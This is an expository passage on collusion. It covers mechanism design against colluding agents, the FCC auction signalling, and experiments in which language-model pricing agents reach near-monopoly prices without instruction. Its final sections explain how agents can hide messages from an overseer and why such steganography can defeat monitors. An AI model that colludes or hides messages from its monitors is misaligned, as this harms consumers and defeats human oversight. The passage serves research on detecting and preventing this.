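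Agents also need money to cover their losses. The fee auction charges every bidder 5/24 before the bidding starts. Even a bidder with no use for the item pays this fee, and recovers it only on average, through the other bidder's bids. The scheme would not work with agents who have no cash or who, like those Jeon studied, can walk away from a loss.

The principal and the agents must all know how likely each type is. The buyer's payment of 2/3 is based on costs running from 0 to 1. If they ran from 0.5 to 1, the right payment would be 5/6, and suppliers with high costs would turn down 2/3. Che and Kim acknowledge that assuming this shared knowledge is demanding and that relaxing the assumption would probably make collusion costly to prevent. The method also requires a stake that the principal can exchange for money, which buyers and sellers have but an overseer of AI systems may not.

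### Correlated types and partial coalitions

To sell the firm, the principal has to redesign the payments so that its own payoff is the same for every combination of reports, while each agent, given its true type, still expects the same payment as before from every report it could make. Such payments always exist when types are independent, but correlation makes an agent's expectations about the others depend on its own type, so the payments have to satisfy more equations.

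With two agents who each have two possible types, there are eight payments, one for each agent in each of the four type combinations, and they must satisfy twelve equations. In general no solution exists, which fits the earlier example of two jobs with correlated costs, where the principal could not get both jobs done for a fixed total below 4. Adding a third agent with three possible types gives 36 payments and only 29 equations. Che and Kim show that a solution then almost always exists, as it does for any larger group. The exception is three agents with two types each, where the equations usually conflict even though there are fewer equations than payments.

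When a solution exists, the principal can reach the first best and leave the agents no rent even though they collude. But the principal must still reward and punish agents according to how their reports compare, as in Cremer and McLean's cross-check. If types are weakly correlated, the rewards and penalties are again very large, and risk and shortage of cash become more serious obstacles.

If only some agents collude, rather than all of them as assumed so far, they can profit at the expense of the other agents as well as the principal. Che and Kim mention construction tenders, where local firms that meet through trade associations may collude against firms from elsewhere. In their solution, the principal identifies two members of the coalition and makes those two bear all the risk in its payments to everyone else. The principal doesn't need to know who else is colluding.

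This works only if types are independent and the outcome is *ex post implementable*, meaning that no agent would regret taking part or reporting honestly even after seeing all the other reports. The second condition protects agents outside the coalition, whatever false reports its members send, and many standard auctions and procurement problems meet it. The guarantee covers only coalitions that contain both identified agents, so a principal that suspects the wrong pair has no protection. Che and Kim leave open whether a principal can stop partial coalitions when types are correlated.

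### Colluding on whether to take part

All of this assumes that agents join the mechanism before they start to collude. If Che and Kim's two suppliers could compare costs before joining, they would refuse the contract whenever both costs were above 2/3. This happens one time in nine, and the buyer then goes without a good it values at more than 2. The bidders in the fee auction would likewise stay away whenever both values were below 5/12.

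Pavlov designed an auction that avoids this problem in the same two-bidder sale. A bidder that stays out pays nothing, and a sole bidder gets the item for 5/9. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the item and pays its bid to the other bidder, which pays 5/9 to the seller. In equilibrium, a bidder with value θ above 1/2 bids θ/3 + 13/36. The seller makes a sale three times in four and receives 5/9 each time, for an average of 5/12 again.

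The bidders sometimes overpay as a pair, because the item sells for 5/9 even when neither values it at more than, say, 0.52. They could agree to buy only when one of them values it above 5/9. The pair would gain about 0.0016 on average, but while bidders with values below 1/2 would gain about 0.015 each, those with values above 5/9 would lose about as much. A bidder who knows that its value is high would therefore veto the plan, and Pavlov proves that for any alternative, some type of bidder would object.

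The veto would disappear if bidders had to commit before learning their values, since each would then expect a small gain. *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction* (Wu, 2025) argues that this is realistic for bidders who meet repeatedly in auctions and judge collusion by its average return. Wu's seller also doesn't know how well the bidders can organise, so it considers the worst arrangement they might prefer to honest play. It does best by setting a fixed price and running the bidders' private auction for them, so that the bidder with the highest value gets the item whenever that value exceeds the price. Honest play then gives the bidders the largest possible gain, which makes collusion less attractive.

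The best price in the two-bidder sale is about 0.577. The table compares the seller's average revenue in four auctions, assuming that colluding bidders choose the plan that is best for the pair among those that both would accept:

| | No collusion | Collusion after joining | Collusion before joining | Commitment before bidders know their values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction with a minimum of 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
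| Fee auction | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| Pavlov's auction | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.384 |
| Wu's fixed price and private auction | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 |

The fee auction is the worst choice for a seller that is wrong about when bidders start to collude. Pavlov's auction does almost as well as Wu's in the last column, but Wu's also guarantees protection against arrangements that hurt the seller more than they help the bidders. This guarantee costs the seller about 8% of its revenue if nobody colludes. The seller also has to pay bidders with low values, which might attract people who don't want the item.

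Pavlov finds that the seller can recover all its revenue only in some environments, even when bidders know their values before they collude. These results cover the sale of a single item to bidders who all belong to the coalition and whose values are independent and identically distributed.

### Fixed prices

A fixed price avoids most of these conditions, because a coalition has no reason to pay an agent that cannot influence anyone else's price. Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, studies a buyer of many identical units whose suppliers' costs rise with each extra unit. If suppliers can pay each other and also trade units, the only collusion-proof mechanisms are those that offer every supplier the same fixed price per unit, apart from lump sums that no report can affect. If one supplier received 8 per unit and another 5, the first could promise extra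 units and pay the second to make some of them.

Each supplier produces until its next unit would cost more than the price, so the lowest-cost suppliers make whatever the buyer gets. The inefficiency is in the quantity, which the buyer does not control, so a car manufacturer that needs a certain number of wheel bearings may receive too few, too many or none. In Che and Kim's example, a buyer offering a fixed price of 2/3 would fail to get the good one-ninth of the time, even if nobody colluded. To be certain of getting it, the buyer would have to offer 1, the same price it pays under collusion in the second-price auction.

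If suppliers can coordinate their reports but not exchange money or units, the buyer can let the price depend on how many of them take part. With three suppliers, it might first offer each of them 9. If one refuses, it offers the remaining two 6, and if another drops out, it offers the last one 4. A group can raise the final price only if a supplier stays in and produces at a loss instead of dropping out. This defence fails if the others can compensate that supplier, and the buyer may gain little from it anyway. Hagen shows that when suppliers' costs are independent and equally distributed, and each unit is worth the same to the buyer, the buyer does best by making all the prices equal.

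Goldberg and Hartline measure how much a seller can lose by fixing a price without knowing demand. If the seller has unlimited copies of a good and knows only that buyers' values lie between 1 and h, no fixed price, even one chosen at random, can guarantee more than a fraction 1/ln h of what the best single price would have earned. That fraction is about 22% when values range from 1 to 100. If the number of copies is limited, no fixed-price scheme can guarantee any constant share of the greatest possible total value.

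### Coalitions of limited size

A seller with many buyers can do better if it accepts a small risk of manipulation. Goldberg and Hartline designed an auction in which, with high probability over the seller's random choices, no coalition of up to t buyers can gain by lying, even if its members pay each other. The seller counts how many buyers would pay each of several possible prices, rounds each count down to a number in a list such as 100, 200 and 400, and charges everyone the price that would earn the most according to the rounded counts. Each number in the list is a fixed multiple of the one before, and the seller chooses the starting point at random.

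A coalition of t buyers can change a count by at most t. Rounding removes this change, and the price stays the same, unless the count is close to a number on the list. If the numbers on the list and the possible prices both double at each step, the seller earns at least a quarter of what the best single price would bring. With about 1,000 buyers willing to pay the possible prices, Goldberg and Hartline's formula gives five colluders at most a 6% chance of being able to manipulate the auction. With 100 buyers the limit rises to 79%, and with 50 the formula guarantees no protection.

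The seller can earn more by rounding more finely, but this makes manipulation easier. Goldberg and Hartline also give a version for a limited number of copies that aims to maximize total value. In that version, the chance of manipulation grows with the size of the coalition relative to the number of copies. They prove only that the auction achieves at least 1/32 of the greatest possible value on average, though its actual performance may be much better. Neither version helps a principal with only a few agents.

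### Coalitions that the principal cannot identify

A principal may not know which agents can collude or what they believe about one another. In *Robust Coalitional Implementation*, Guo and Yannelis (2020) ask which rules for turning agents' types into outcomes the principal can still carry out. One requirement is that for every coalition and every false report it could make, at least one member would gain nothing from the lie, whatever the types of the agents outside the coalition. Another is that when agents settle on a pattern of lies that changes the outcome, one of them must be able to profit by exposing it. The reward for exposing the lies must not tempt any coalition to raise a false alarm.

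Their example is a public project whose size depends on two people's reports. Each person's value per unit is 0, 0.5 or 1, the size of the project is the sum of the reported values, and each person pays half the square of the value they report. Neither person gains by lying alone. But if both values are 0.5, each person gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.125 = 0.375 when both report honestly and 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 when both claim a value of 1. Both gain without paying each other anything. If values can only be 0 or 1, no such joint lie exists and the rule meets the requirements.

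A principal that wants this protection may therefore have to give up rules that adjust the outcome closely to agents' reports. A rule that ignores reports always provides it, even if the outcome is wasteful. Guo and Yannelis also find that a principal that knows which coalitions can form may benefit from them. In a second example, two people want the same outcome as the principal, but each knows only half of what determines it. Acting separately, they can get stuck on a project of the wrong size because neither expects to gain by changing their own report. If they pool what they know, they correct the mistake.

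These guarantees cover only joint lies from which every member of the coalition gains directly. Suppose one of the two people in the public project has a value of 0 and the other has a value of 1. If the first person claims a value of 1, the first person loses 0.5 and the second gains 1. They could share the net gain of 0.5, but only if the second person actually pays the first after the project has gone ahead.

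## How agents keep an agreement that no court enforces

Many side contracts depend on a promise to pay later. Anna owes Bruno 15 for standing aside in the second-price auction, but once she has the item, she has no reason to pay him. Laffont and Martimort's models assume that such promises are kept. Real colluders need a substitute for the court, which could be the auction's own rules, the prospect of meeting again, or the ability to read or predict a partner's decisions.

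### Auctions in which cheating does not pay

Bruno could also break the deal himself by bidding after he has agreed not to. Whether he would gain from this depends on the type of auction. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) shows that cartels are stable in open auctions with rising bids, but not in first-price auctions, where bidders submit sealed bids and the winner pays its own bid.

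In the second-price auction, Bruno has no reason to cheat, because he would have to outbid Anna's 100 for an item worth 80 to him. In a first-price auction, Anna profits from the deal only if she lowers her bid, say to 51, just above Clara's value of 50. Bruno can then bid 52 and gain 28. Anna could protect herself by bidding 80, but then the deal would save her nothing.

In a second-price auction, Anna can also pay Bruno the 15 in advance, as the banker in Graham and Marshall's ring does, because he gains nothing by cheating. In a first-price auction, Bruno could take the money and bid 52 anyway. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, likewise find that cartels that cannot control their members' bids can eliminate all competition among their members at second-price auctions, but not at first-price auctions.

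Von Ungern-Sternberg (1988), in *Cartel Stability in Sealed Bid Second Price Auctions*, shows that these auctions greatly facilitate collusion even when the ring's chosen winner is not the member who values the item most. Suppose Anna values the item more than Bruno does, but they agree that he should win. He can bid 200 and pay only the next-highest bid, 50. Anna stays out because she would have to pay 200 to beat him. In an open auction, she could wait until the price reached 80 and then outbid him.

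A principal that expects collusion therefore has a reason to prefer a first-price auction, although bidding their true values is no longer the bidders' best strategy in it. Robinson suggests that the threat of cartels may help explain why sellers use this format so often. But the argument concerns a single auction, and bidders who meet repeatedly have more to lose by cheating on each other.

### The prospect of meeting again

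Suppose two agents each earn C per round while both keep their agreement. An agent that cheats earns D in that round, but its partner then stops cooperating for good, and each earns P in every later round. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be what one unit of profit in the next round is worth to an agent now. It is close to 1 for a patient agent and equals 0 for one that cares only about the present. A chance that there will be no next round can also lower δ.

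Keeping the agreement forever is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

and cheating now is worth

D + δP/(1 − δ).

The agent keeps the agreement if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The top of the fraction is what an agent gains by cheating for one round, and the bottom is the drop in its profit when the punishment begins. If an agent earns 90 in a round when it cheats, 50 when it colludes and 20 when it is punished, the agreement holds when δ is at least 40/70, or about 0.57. At a δ of 0.5, keeping the agreement is worth 100 and cheating is worth 110. At 0.6, keeping it is worth 125 and cheating is worth 120.

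*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to two sellers who agree on a high price. Both sellers must meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to break the agreement. A higher agreed price also requires more patience, because a seller gains more by undercutting it.

Punishment is possible only if the partner notices the cheating. If it does so with probability ρ, the condition becomes

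δ ≥ (D − C)/[D − C + ρ(C − P)].

With the same profits, the required δ rises from 0.57 when agents always notice cheating to 0.73 when they notice it half the time and 0.93 when they notice it one time in ten. Agents that want to punish each other must therefore see enough of what the others do.

The argument also requires that the agents not know which round is the last. If they know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so a threat to stop cooperating cannot deter cheating in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the agreement fails from the start. Even when the condition holds, it shows only that an agreement can last. Many agreements may satisfy it, and so does having no agreement, so the agents still have to find one and settle on it.

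### Programs that read each other

Agents that meet only once can still cooperate if they act through programs that can read each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers players who each submit a program to play on their behalf. One such program compares its code with that of the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects.

With the profits used above, two players who submit this program earn 50 each. A player who submits anything else faces a partner that defects, and earns at most 20. The two programs therefore form a *program equilibrium*, meaning that no player would do better by submitting a different program, even though the players meet only once. With any number of players, the same method can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if all the others tried to minimize its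 payoff, because the programs can specify a punishment for each player that might deviate.

Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so players still have to settle on the cooperative program. They also have to write it identically, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this reason. They study programs that run the other player's program instead of comparing its text, and so treat two programs alike if they act alike.

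In Laffont and Martimort's models, the main obstacle to collusion is that agents don't know each other's types. Readable programs might also remove this obstacle. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to players with private information, whose programs can decide whether to disclose it based on the other players' programs. An agent could then reveal its type only to a partner committed to using the information as agreed.

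Some businesses make simpler conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. A seller that undercuts such a rival gains no customers, because the rival's price falls too, so every seller does best by charging the monopoly price. Customers and courts enforce these promises, which keep prices high.

Program equilibrium requires that the program a player reads is the one that will run. This condition is hard for language models to meet because nobody can reliably predict a model's decisions by inspecting the billions of numbers that define it. But two copies of the same model might not need to inspect each other. If they have the same instructions and information, each can expect the other to choose as it does.

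Suppose that an agent that keeps the agreement while its partner cheats earns 10, and that two copies choose alike with probability r. If a copy treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, it expects 50r + 10(1 − r) from cooperating and 20r + 90(1 − r) from cheating, so cooperating looks better when r is above about 0.73. But a copy that considers only the effects of its own action will cheat, because its choice doesn't cause its partner's, and cheating earns 90 rather than 50 if the partner cooperates and 20 rather than 10 if the partner cheats. If both copies reason this way, both cheat and earn 20 each. Copies can predict each other more easily, but that alone doesn't make them collude.

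### Collusion with and without messages

*Tacit collusion* needs no message, because agents coordinate by watching what the others do and anticipating how they will respond. Competition law generally requires an agreement, so it may not cover tacit collusion. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) gives an example with two identical items and two bidders. Each bidder values the two items equally, at some amount from 0 to 100. The price rises from zero until the bidders together want no more than two items, and a bidder can reduce its demand but not raise it again.

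A bidder who values each of two items at 60 gains 60 if it and its rival both settle for one immediately, because each then gets an item for nothing. If it holds out for both while its rival keeps bidding for one, it gains only 36 on average, because it wins both only when the rival's value is below 60, and it pays that value for each. Under plausible assumptions, both bidders settle for one item immediately and the seller receives nothing.

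Here the obvious split is one item each. When there are many different items and bidders want different ones, the bidders may need to tell each other which split they have in mind. Cramton and Schwartz found bidders doing this in an auction that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held from August 1996 to January 1997. It offered 1,479 licences for mobile services, three in each of 493 numbered local markets. All were on sale at the same time, and bidding continued until a round passed with no new bids. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name.

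Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so the last three digits cost almost nothing. Some bidders used those digits to name a market. The telephone companies US West and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, which McLeod had held at $287,000 since round 24. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more to take it back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, US West bid $62,378 for a licence that McLeod held in Marshalltown, Iowa. McLeod made no further bid for Rochester, and US West won it for $1,059,000.

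Bidders used market codes in the digits of their bids to explain a punishment, but they could also retaliate without them, since a rival could often work out why someone had suddenly bid on its licence. Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and identified 37 bouts of retaliation. Bidders won the licence they wanted in 12 of the 23 bouts with market codes and 7 of the 14 without. The sample is small, and the search left out some cases in which retaliation without codes might have worked very quickly, but the results don't suggest that the codes were essential.

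Cramton and Schwartz compared prices in the markets where bidders retaliated successfully with the prices they would expect from markets without signalling, and estimated that the seller lost only $12 million to $18 million out of more than $2 billion. But this may miss most of the effect, because bidders had a reason to retaliate only where competition was already pushing up the price, and the threat of retaliation may have been enough to keep prices down elsewhere.

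Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. In the two blocks of licences with weaker competition, they paid $2.52 per person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. Part of the gap came from Sprint, which paid far more than the rest. After allowing for Sprint and for differences between markets, the estimated prices were $3.06 for the six and $4.41 for the others. Signalling may explain this gap, but the six may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to signalling, and Cramton and Schwartz describe their evidence of signalling as circumstantial.

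The FCC responded with click-box bidding, in which bidders choose how many fixed increments to add to the current price instead of typing an amount. Bidders could no longer signal through the digits of their bids, but they could still retaliate. Cramton and Schwartz also recommend attracting more competitors, because signalling bidders had a smaller price advantage where competition was stronger.

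### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Software can reach high prices without even this kind of signal. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that set prices by *Q-learning*, in which a program estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in each situation. The programs could not communicate and were not told to collude. With enough time to learn, they charged more than the competitive price, at which no seller could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. They also punished a seller that cut its price, then gradually returned to the high price.

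Researchers disagree about how to interpret such results, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises several objections. A program that stops experimenting too soon may never discover that undercutting is profitable, so its high price may reflect poor learning rather than fear of punishment. Whether prices end up competitive can also depend on the learning rule, for example on whether a program estimates what it would have earned from prices it did not try. Programs of this kind also need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them, so it was unclear whether firms would use them.

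In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested models that need no such training. In their main experiment, two GPT-4 agents each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also a computer program. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

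Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. Agents with the second set charged 1.69 on average. Agents with the first charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their joint profits came close to a monopolist's. By wording its instructions differently, a firm could unintentionally raise its prices towards the monopoly level.

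To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, Fish and colleagues took runs back to an early round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the next price by an average of 0.039. A plan to undercut the competitor lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so fear of price wars seems to be only part of the explanation.

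### Where the evidence on language models stands

Newer models also charge high prices. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The agents charged 1.79 on average and earned a little under half of the extra profit a monopolist could have made.

Keppo and colleagues tested how well this collusion survives when agents differ. They used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 in a market with the same demand and costs, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each condition. They made agents patient or impatient by giving them a discount factor of 0.95 or 0. The table compares average prices with the competitive price for the same number of sellers:

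| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 1.47 | 10% |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 7% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

The first four rows fit the theory well, since impatience and poor monitoring both weaken collusion. The last two rows differ from Keppo and colleagues' own account, which reports increases of only 11% for four sellers and 3% for five because it compares every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But more sellers would push the competitive price down. Lee calculates it as 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the same method gives 1.31 for five. Five sellers never settled on a common price, and the figure of 1.51 is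 the average of the lowest prices at the end of each run, but it is still well above the competitive level. Adding sellers made coordination slower and less stable without restoring competition.

Coordination was less successful between different kinds of software. A language model and a Q-learning program never settled on a stable high price, but a larger and a smaller version of the same language model settled on one 21% above the competitive price, with the smaller model following the larger.

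Lee tested whether models from different companies collude less than copies of one model. Copies share a decision rule, which ought to help them find a common price and predict how the others will react to a price cut. Lee ran four-seller markets for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, they earned 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. Copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite earned 72%, and copies of a DeepSeek model earned 24%. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano earned none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

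Overall, mixed markets were no less collusive than markets of copies, though markets with one seller from each company, and only those, were significantly less collusive than the average market of copies. *Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, studies firms that choose how much of each of two products to sell. Language models in such markets can divide the products without communicating, with each model concentrating on one. Lee reports that pairs from different companies did this about as much as pairs of the same model. A principal therefore can't assume that buying models from several companies will prevent tacit collusion.

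It is less clear that a threat of punishment keeps these prices high. In Lee's market, a seller that undercut three rivals charging the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one round, while competitive pricing would earn it 0.08. By the condition derived above, the agreement needs a δ of at least 0.54, which is not demanding for an agent told to maximise long-run profit. But once prices had settled, Gemini, which tended to lead prices up in mixed markets, cut its price only about one time in five when a rival undercut it. The sellers that followed it charged a few cents less and earned more. In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, agents responded to a rival's 10-cent price cut by lowering their own prices only about 1 cent in the next round with the first set of instructions, and less with the second.

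The models may simply be reluctant to undercut rivals, perhaps because of their training. If so, their patience would not reliably predict when they collude. Fish and colleagues found that telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones had almost no effect on their prices, whereas Keppo and colleagues' agents priced competitively when given a discount factor of zero. The strength of the instruction may explain the difference, since preferring earlier profits is much weaker than ignoring future ones entirely.

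Experimental results also differ on whether telling models not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Lee reports that in experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, instructions prohibiting collusion did not reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

Studies of real markets mostly concern older pricing software. Lee cites a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Other research found patterns consistent with tacit collusion among automated sellers on Amazon. These findings make the laboratory results more plausible, but they don't show that language models raise prices in practice. Keppo and colleagues note that firms began using these models for pricing too recently for large-scale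 public data to be available.

Most of these experiments also make tacit collusion unusually easy, because the same agents meet hundreds of times and can see each other's prices. Agents that meet once, hold different private information or need to divide up complicated tasks are more likely to need messages to collude. Fish and colleagues allowed no communication except through prices, but they point to an experiment by the company Andon Labs (2026) in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

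## How a hidden message escapes an observer

US West sent messages by putting market numbers in its bids, but anyone could read them in the published record. If an overseer punishes such signals, agents need messages that look like the ones they would have sent anyway.

### Freedom and shared knowledge

A message can carry a second meaning only if the agent has some choice about what to say. Click-box bidding took that choice away from bidders in the FCC's auctions. Agents that write ordinary prose have far more freedom because they can word the same report in many acceptable ways. The *covertext distribution* describes this freedom by giving the probability of each message an agent might send when it has nothing to hide.

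The receiver also has to know what to look for. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, point out that the two agents must agree on a set of hidden messages and on how to encode and decode them, without discussing any of this where the overseer can read it. Ideally the scheme would be *common knowledge*, meaning that each agent knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, but in practice something weaker is often enough.

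Agents might get this shared knowledge from their instructions or their training. They might also find a *focal point*, an option that stands out so clearly that each expects the other to choose it. Or they might build the knowledge up through repeated interaction. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), pairs of language-model agents with no codebook developed conventions this way while a monitor read every message.

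### Cachin's measure

An overseer that reads a text has to decide whether it is ordinary or carries a hidden message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats this as a statistical test. Let C(x) be the probability of text x in ordinary communication, and S(x) its probability when the sender is hiding something. The *relative entropy* between the two distributions, measured in bits, is

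D(C‖S) = Σ C(x)·log₂[C(x)/S(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is zero if every text is equally likely in both cases, and otherwise positive. Suppose that an agent's reports are normally long half the time, but that 60% of them are long when it hides messages, and that they don't differ in any other way. The relative entropy is then

0.5·log₂(0.5/0.6) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.03 bits.

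This number limits what any observer can achieve. Let α be the share of ordinary texts that set off a false alarm, and β the share of message-bearing texts that the observer misses. Then

α·log₂[α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α)·log₂[(1 − α)/β] ≤ D(C‖S).

The left side is the relative entropy between the observer's verdicts on the two kinds of text. It cannot exceed the right side, because reducing a whole text to a verdict of "ordinary" or "suspicious" only throws information away. For an observer that accepts false alarms on 5% of ordinary texts, the inequality gives these limits:

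| Relative entropy (bits) | Largest share of message-bearing texts the observer can catch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 1 | 60% |

If texts with hidden messages have exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary texts, the observer can only guess which is which. Whatever rule it uses, it will flag both kinds equally often, so an observer that flags 5% of ordinary texts also flags 5% of those with hidden messages. If it believed that one text in ten hid a message, reading a text would not change its estimate for that text. A more intelligent observer would do no better, because the text contains no evidence either way.

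Small differences add up over many reports, however. If the agent's reports are independent, their relative entropies can be added, so 34 reports like those in the example total about 1 bit. An observer could catch very few senders from a single report, but may be able to catch 60% of them by studying all 34. A sender using an imperfect method can therefore stay hidden for a while if it sends little, while a method with a relative entropy of exactly zero remains safe no matter how much the sender sends.

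### Observers with limited computing power

Cachin's limits apply even to an observer with unlimited time and computers. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, ask only that hidden messages escape observers that could exist in practice. They define security through a game:

1. The observer collects as many ordinary messages as it likes.
2. It then gets access to a second source. This either produces more ordinary messages or hides texts that the observer itself has chosen.
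3. The observer says which of the two it thinks the source is doing.

The observer's *advantage* is the difference between how often it outputs "hiding" when the source is hiding something and how often it does so when the source is not. A method is secure if every observer with reasonable computing time has a negligible advantage. Computing time is reasonable if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the secret key that sender and receiver share. An advantage is negligible if it falls below one divided by any fixed power of the key length once the key is long enough.

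Under this definition, the two kinds of text can differ a great deal in principle, as long as finding the difference takes too much computation. An observer that tried every possible key might find the right one, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The weaker guarantee also lets the agents use one short key for many messages, whereas perfect security typically requires them to share as many random bits as they want to hide.

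Hopper and colleagues prove that secure methods of this kind exist if and only if *one-way functions* do, meaning functions that a computer can calculate easily but cannot feasibly reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on these functions. An overseer therefore can't expect a general way to detect hidden messages unless it also expects ordinary encryption to fail.

The proof requires that no possible next block of text has a probability of one half or more at any point in the conversation. It also requires that the sender can draw several alternative continuations from the same point. Hopper and colleagues call this second requirement the weakest point of their methods, because a human writer may be unable to meet it and a real warden would exploit that. A language model comes much closer to meeting it, since its operator can run the model repeatedly from the same text.

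### What perfectly secure schemes prove

For a long time, the known methods with a relative entropy of exactly zero worked only for special covertext distributions. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) presented what they believe is the first such method for any known distribution. They prove that a method is perfectly secure exactly when it pairs random-looking messages with texts so that each text still appears as often as it ordinarily would. They also identify which of these pairings carry the most information.

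In tests on the language model GPT-2, a speech model and an image model, the method's measured relative entropy was about as small as the computer's rounding errors. The values for three earlier methods were generally many orders of magnitude larger. Rounding may still leave traces, and *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) cites research that looks for such traces in schemes described as provably secure.

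The theorem also assumes that sender, receiver and observer all know the exact covertext distribution. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider this often unrealistic, because even good models reproduce human writing imperfectly and what people normally write changes over time. For example, an overseer that expects a human letter could find a text suspicious even if it perfectly matches GPT-2's usual output.

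When the agents are language models, the overseer may not know the distribution either. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026) explains why this is a problem for monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers. To learn what innocent reasoning looks like, an overseer would need examples it knows to be innocent, but it can't identify these without already having a way to detect hidden messages. Normal reasoning also varies between models, so examples from one may not help with another.

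Overseers often look for hidden messages by checking for text that seems odd or hard to read. Anwar and colleagues argue that this method can miss hidden messages that look normal and flag strange wording that is a harmless result of training. They propose also watching what the receiver does with a text, which may reveal a message that reading the text does not.

The agents usually need a secret key too, which they must have exchanged beforehand over a secure channel. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, show that the agents don't need a key if the hidden message already looks like random noise. They can then use a publicly known method, because an observer who extracts the message can't tell it from noise. The agents still need to encrypt a meaningful message to make it look like noise, but they can use public-key encryption, which doesn't require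 a secret shared in advance.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the overseer only reads the texts and that each one arrives unchanged. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) warns that a guarantee against detection does not ensure that a hidden message survives rewriting. Hopper and colleagues prove that hidden messages can survive an overseer that makes only limited changes, though they say their most general method appears impractical. An overseer that could replace every text with a new one of the same kind would destroy anything hidden in the original.

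These proofs concern software that calculates the probability of each possible text and controls which one it sends. A language model that is only told to hide a message has to do both within the text it writes. Motwani and colleagues list the abilities it would need for perfect security, including simulating its own output probabilities and storing long random keys. The proofs show that some program could hide messages perfectly, but not whether a given model can.

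### How much a hidden message can carry

The *capacity* of a hidden channel is the amount of information it can carry without becoming detectable. Under perfect security, it cannot exceed the entropy of the covertext distribution, which measures how unpredictable ordinary messages are:

H(C) = −Σ C(x)·log₂ C(x)

If an agent could equally well send any of eight messages, the entropy is 3 bits, enough to pick out one of the eight. If some messages are much more common than others, the entropy is lower, because a sender that used the rare ones too often would give itself away. Take an agent that can only answer yes or no:

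| Share of ordinary answers that are "yes" | Entropy per answer (bits) | Fewest answers that can carry ten hidden bits on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 22 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 124 |

How much an agent can hide in its answers depends on how unpredictable they are to the observer. If the observer already knows the correct answer to each question, and an honest agent always gives it, the entropy is zero and the agent can't hide anything.

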